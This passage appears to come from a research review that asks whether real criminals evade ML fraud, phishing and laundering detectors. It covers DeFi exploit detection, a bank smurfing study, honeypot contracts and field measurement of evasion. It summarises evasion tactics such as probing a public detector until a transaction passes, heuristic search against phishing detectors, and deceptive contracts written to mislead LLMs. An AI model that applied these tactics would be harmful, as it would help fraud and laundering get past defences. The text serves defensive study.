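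Attackers can also close the gap between deploying a contract and attacking. *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy, 2025) notes that some do both within the same block, while others attack from an ordinary account without deploying a contract at all. The paper proposes running the detector inside the smart contract it protects, where it can check every transaction regardless of the route. In an evaluation using data from 298 real exploits, one version caught over 97% of the attacks held back for testing. Together with its F1 score of 82%, this implies that nearly three in ten of its alarms were false.

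Anyone can download a detector stored on a public ledger and test transactions against it for free until one passes. Storing it there would give real attackers the full access that white-box experiments assume.

### Do money launderers know banks' alert thresholds?

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. By the mid-1980s, criminals were splitting large sums into smaller payments to stay below that public threshold, a practice known as smurfing, and Congress outlawed it in 1986. Banks now also set their own confidential thresholds, which a corrupt employee could leak. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025) looked for signs of such a leak at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients.

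If launderers knew a threshold, there should be unusually many payments just below it and unusually few just above. The researchers grouped payments by size, fitted a smooth curve to the groups away from the threshold, and used the curve to predict the groups near it. They then calculated

ζ = (observed − predicted, just below) + (predicted − observed, above)

Suppose the curve predicts 6% of payments just below the threshold and 5% above it, but the real shares are 6.5% and 4.6%. Then ζ is the 0.5% excess below the threshold plus the 0.4% shortfall above it, or 0.9% of all payments. To allow for chance, the researchers redrew the data at random 10,000 times and set a lower limit at the value that 95% of the results exceeded. They counted a lower limit above zero as a sign of smurfing.

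The data covered two confidential types of payment from 2019. The table shows ζ, with the lower limit in brackets, for one of the ranges tested. In the simulations, the researchers split a known share of payments.

| | Type A (about 50,000 payments) | Type B (about 250,000 payments) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, none split | −0.46% (−0.85%) | −0.02% (−0.23%) |
| Simulated, 0.1% split | −0.15% (−0.57%) | 0.30% (0.10%) |
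| Simulated, 0.5% split | 1.05% (0.61%) | 1.50% (1.29%) |
| Real payments | −3.22% (−3.61%) | −0.27% (−0.45%) |

Jensen and colleagues found no evidence of smurfing in the real payments in any range. The closest result was for type B over a narrower range, where ζ was 0.12% with a lower limit of −0.01%.

Smurfing cannot make ζ strongly negative, so the −3.22% for type A suggests that the curve fits the real payments badly. Splitting 0.5% of payments in the simulation raised ζ by only about 1.5 points, so the real data could contain that much smurfing and still give a negative result.

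The bank later dropped the type A threshold, which allowed a second test. Jensen and colleagues compared payments from the month before the change with those from the same period a year later, and found no significant difference (p = 0.26). But if volumes were similar to those in 2019, each month had only about 4,000 payments, so the test would normally detect a change only if about 3% of them shifted. Also, launderers who knew about the old threshold but not that it was gone would have kept splitting their payments.

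Both tests are designed to detect people who know a specific threshold and keep their payments close to it, so they would miss a cautious launderer who makes much smaller payments. The thresholds are also simple rules, not learned models, although the bank uses some models as well. Even so, the study found no sign that real launderers knew one confidential threshold, whereas the simulated launderers who redirected transfers knew the whole detector.

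### Copied exploits and new kinds of phishing

Many DeFi attackers reuse a method that has already worked. Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *GenDetect* that over 69% of the attacks they analysed closely resembled earlier ones. They counted more than 750 repeats in three years, with total losses of about $2 billion. In February 2024, for example, an attacker exploited a token contract that mishandled transfers from an account to itself, and withdrew more than the account held. Similar attacks continued into 2025.

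Some copycats reuse an entire contract, while others change the amounts or the order of the steps. These changes can defeat a detector that looks for an exact sequence, but they are weak evidence of deliberate evasion, because a copycat has to adapt the exploit to a new victim anyway and may never have thought about detectors.

GenDetect turns one known attack into a rule for catching its variants. It translates each step into a financial action, such as a swap or a loan, removes steps that seem irrelevant, and compares the rest with the known attack. It achieved an F1 score of 98% on one collection of attacks and an accuracy of 76% on a second collection that it had not been trained on. It also found 56 previously unreported attacks, so some offenders had escaped notice while using familiar methods.

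Early Ethereum phishing scams persuaded victims to send money directly. *Dissecting Payload-based Transaction Phishing on Ethereum* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examines newer scams, in which the victim signs an instruction to a smart contract without understanding it. In one, the victim seems to be selling a digital collectible for 5 ETH on a legitimate marketplace. But the scammer has set the marketplace fee to 100%, payable to themselves, so they get the collectible and their 5 ETH back.

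They found 130,637 such transactions over 300 days in 2023, with losses of $341.9 million. A detector trained on plain transfers could miss many of them, because the theft depends on the instruction rather than an unusual payment. The scammers spent about 13.4 ETH a day on fees for address poisoning alone, which supports the view that transaction fees are a weak deterrent.

A still newer form of phishing uses an Ethereum feature that lets an ordinary account run a contract's code. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *EIP-7702 Phishing Attack* that tricking a victim into signing once can give a scammer lasting control of the victim's account. They also linked much of the feature's early use to a few groups of contracts associated with crime. This form of phishing became possible when Ethereum added the feature, so its appearance does not show that detection drove scammers away from older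 methods. Showing that would require following the same scammers before and after detectors began to catch them.

### Contracts that trap people

Some deceptive contracts target people who read their code. Ferreira Torres, Steichen and State (2019), in *The Art of The Scam*, studied "honeypots", contracts that appear to contain a flaw anyone could use to steal their ether. To exploit the flaw, the would-be thief must first send some money, and a second, hidden trick then traps it.

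One contract design appears to pay its full balance to anyone who sends at least as much as it holds. If it holds 1 ETH, sending 1.5 ETH seems to guarantee a profit. But Ethereum adds the payment to the balance before the contract runs its check, so the contract compares 1.5 ETH with 2.5 ETH, pays nothing and keeps the money.

The researchers used their tool, HoneyBadger, to search more than 2 million contracts. They identified 690 honeypots and 240 victims, and estimated the creators' total profit at over $90,000, or roughly $375 per victim. When they checked the tool's findings by hand, 87% were correct.

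These contracts show that scammers write misleading code for real use, but not that they write it to fool a classifier. Scammers who write honeypots want people to read the code and find the false flaw. Attackers who write exploiter contracts usually don't want their code read, and Ren and colleagues found that over 98% of those contracts had no published source code. Neither group had the same aim as whoever wrote the purpose-built contracts that misled LLMs.

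### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics, while researchers concentrate on sophisticated algorithms. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They also point to deployed systems such as Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that combine machine learning with other checks. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including repeated probing, and few cases reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. An attacker may get no immediate response and may not know that a model is involved.

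CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* describes a 2021 contest in which teams had to modify 10 pages to fool seven phishing detectors without changing how the pages looked. Ties went to the team with fewer queries. The winners used 320 queries but were the last of the top teams to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than an optimisation algorithm. A criminal might well prefer the faster method, yet research papers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries and ignore the attacker's time.

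More recent work repeats the argument without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese for the claim that no known network intrusion has used gradients. It adds that outsiders cannot normally query intrusion detectors, and that random changes made without knowledge of the model are the most practical attack.

Attackers can optimise without gradients. Nasr and colleagues suggest that their attack on Gmail's file classifier could use random changes instead, keeping whichever worked best. In *Adversarial Attacks on Phishing Webpage Detectors via Heuristic Search Techniques*, Lo Re, Morana and Rizzo evaded detectors using search methods that include simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change that makes the result worse. This helps it escape the dead ends that stop a greedy search. McFadden and colleagues'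 Android experiment showed that even random additions often work if the attacker can keep resubmitting. However, all of these attackers were researchers, and trial and error still requires some response from the detector.

AI agents could also edit a page or contract, check that it still works, test it and try again, which now requires an expert. Schefold did something similar by revising deceptive contracts in response to the clues an LLM had noticed. There is little evidence that criminals do this. Emily Jia of the security company ReliaQuest reports that they mostly use AI to speed up familiar methods, such as by producing more convincing phishing pages. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) states that attackers used LLMs to expand the hidden-text campaigns, but it is a weak source because it is an AI-generated summary.

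The Apruzzese poster quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, not optimisation. If he is right, AI agents could make evasion much cheaper without making gradients any more useful to criminals.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that some attackers use gradients. One can't tell from an altered page how its author chose the changes, and an incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported.

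### Why field data cannot give an evasion rate

To calculate an evasion rate, an operator needs to know how many offenders tried to evade a detector and how many succeeded. Operators rarely know either number. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 phishing pages, blocks 800 and passes 200. If victims report 20 of the 200, the operator knows of 820 phishing pages and calculates a miss rate of 2.4%, when the true rate is 20%. If victims reported 100, the calculated rate would rise to 11%, even though the detector still missed 200 pages.

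Even these rates would not measure evasion, because some of the missed pages would have got through without any disguise.

Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe how a commercial detector creates such a gap. It blocks pages it identifies with high confidence as imitations of a brand, passes those with low scores and sends uncertain ones to human analysts. The analysts therefore see the near misses but not the phishing pages that scored low. The researchers showed some of the near misses to 126 people without mentioning phishing. The best pages fooled most participants, including IT experts.

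Records that depend on victims' reports are least likely to include the most successful attacks. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, studied messages that had passed every filter at five companies over ten months. They knew about these messages only because the recipients had recognised and reported them, so any message that fooled both the filters and the recipient would be missing from the data.

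A public ledger reduces this problem because investigators can search old transactions for attacks that everyone missed, as Cai and colleagues did. But they still tend to find what they already know how to recognise. For example, Ferreira Torres and colleagues built HoneyBadger around eight tricks drawn from 24 known honeypots, so it could have missed a trap based on a ninth. A theft victim can notice missing money, but successful laundering gives nobody a reason to complain, so laundering is harder to count than theft.

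### What a detector's own records could show

An operator could estimate the miss rate by investigating a random sample of the accounts the detector passes. The sample would have to be large, because if one passed account in 1,000 belongs to a criminal, checking 10,000 would uncover only about ten. The operator could reduce the work by checking more of the accounts with high scores and correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. Even a thorough investigation would miss some criminals, so the estimate would be a minimum.

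Finding deliberate evasion requires a history of scores, including those that raised no alarm. The operator could apply Jensen and colleagues' method to these scores and look for an unusual cluster just below the alarm threshold. If the operator then secretly changed the threshold and the cluster moved with it, offenders would probably be getting feedback from the system. A long record also provides a baseline, and Microsoft could date the start of the invisible-character campaign because its rule was already running.

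Another comparison is between accounts just above and just below the threshold, which are nearly alike except that the detector flags only one group. Suppose an exchange freezes withdrawals from the flagged accounts. If their owners' other accounts soon start to behave differently and the unflagged group does not, the freeze probably caused the change. The operator would then have to check whether the accounts that changed were still moving criminal money, since some owners may have stopped doing so.

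For confirmed thefts, the operator should also check whether the detector received the transaction before it took effect. If it did and gave a low score, the model failed. If it received nothing, the attacker bypassed it, and a more robust model would not have helped.
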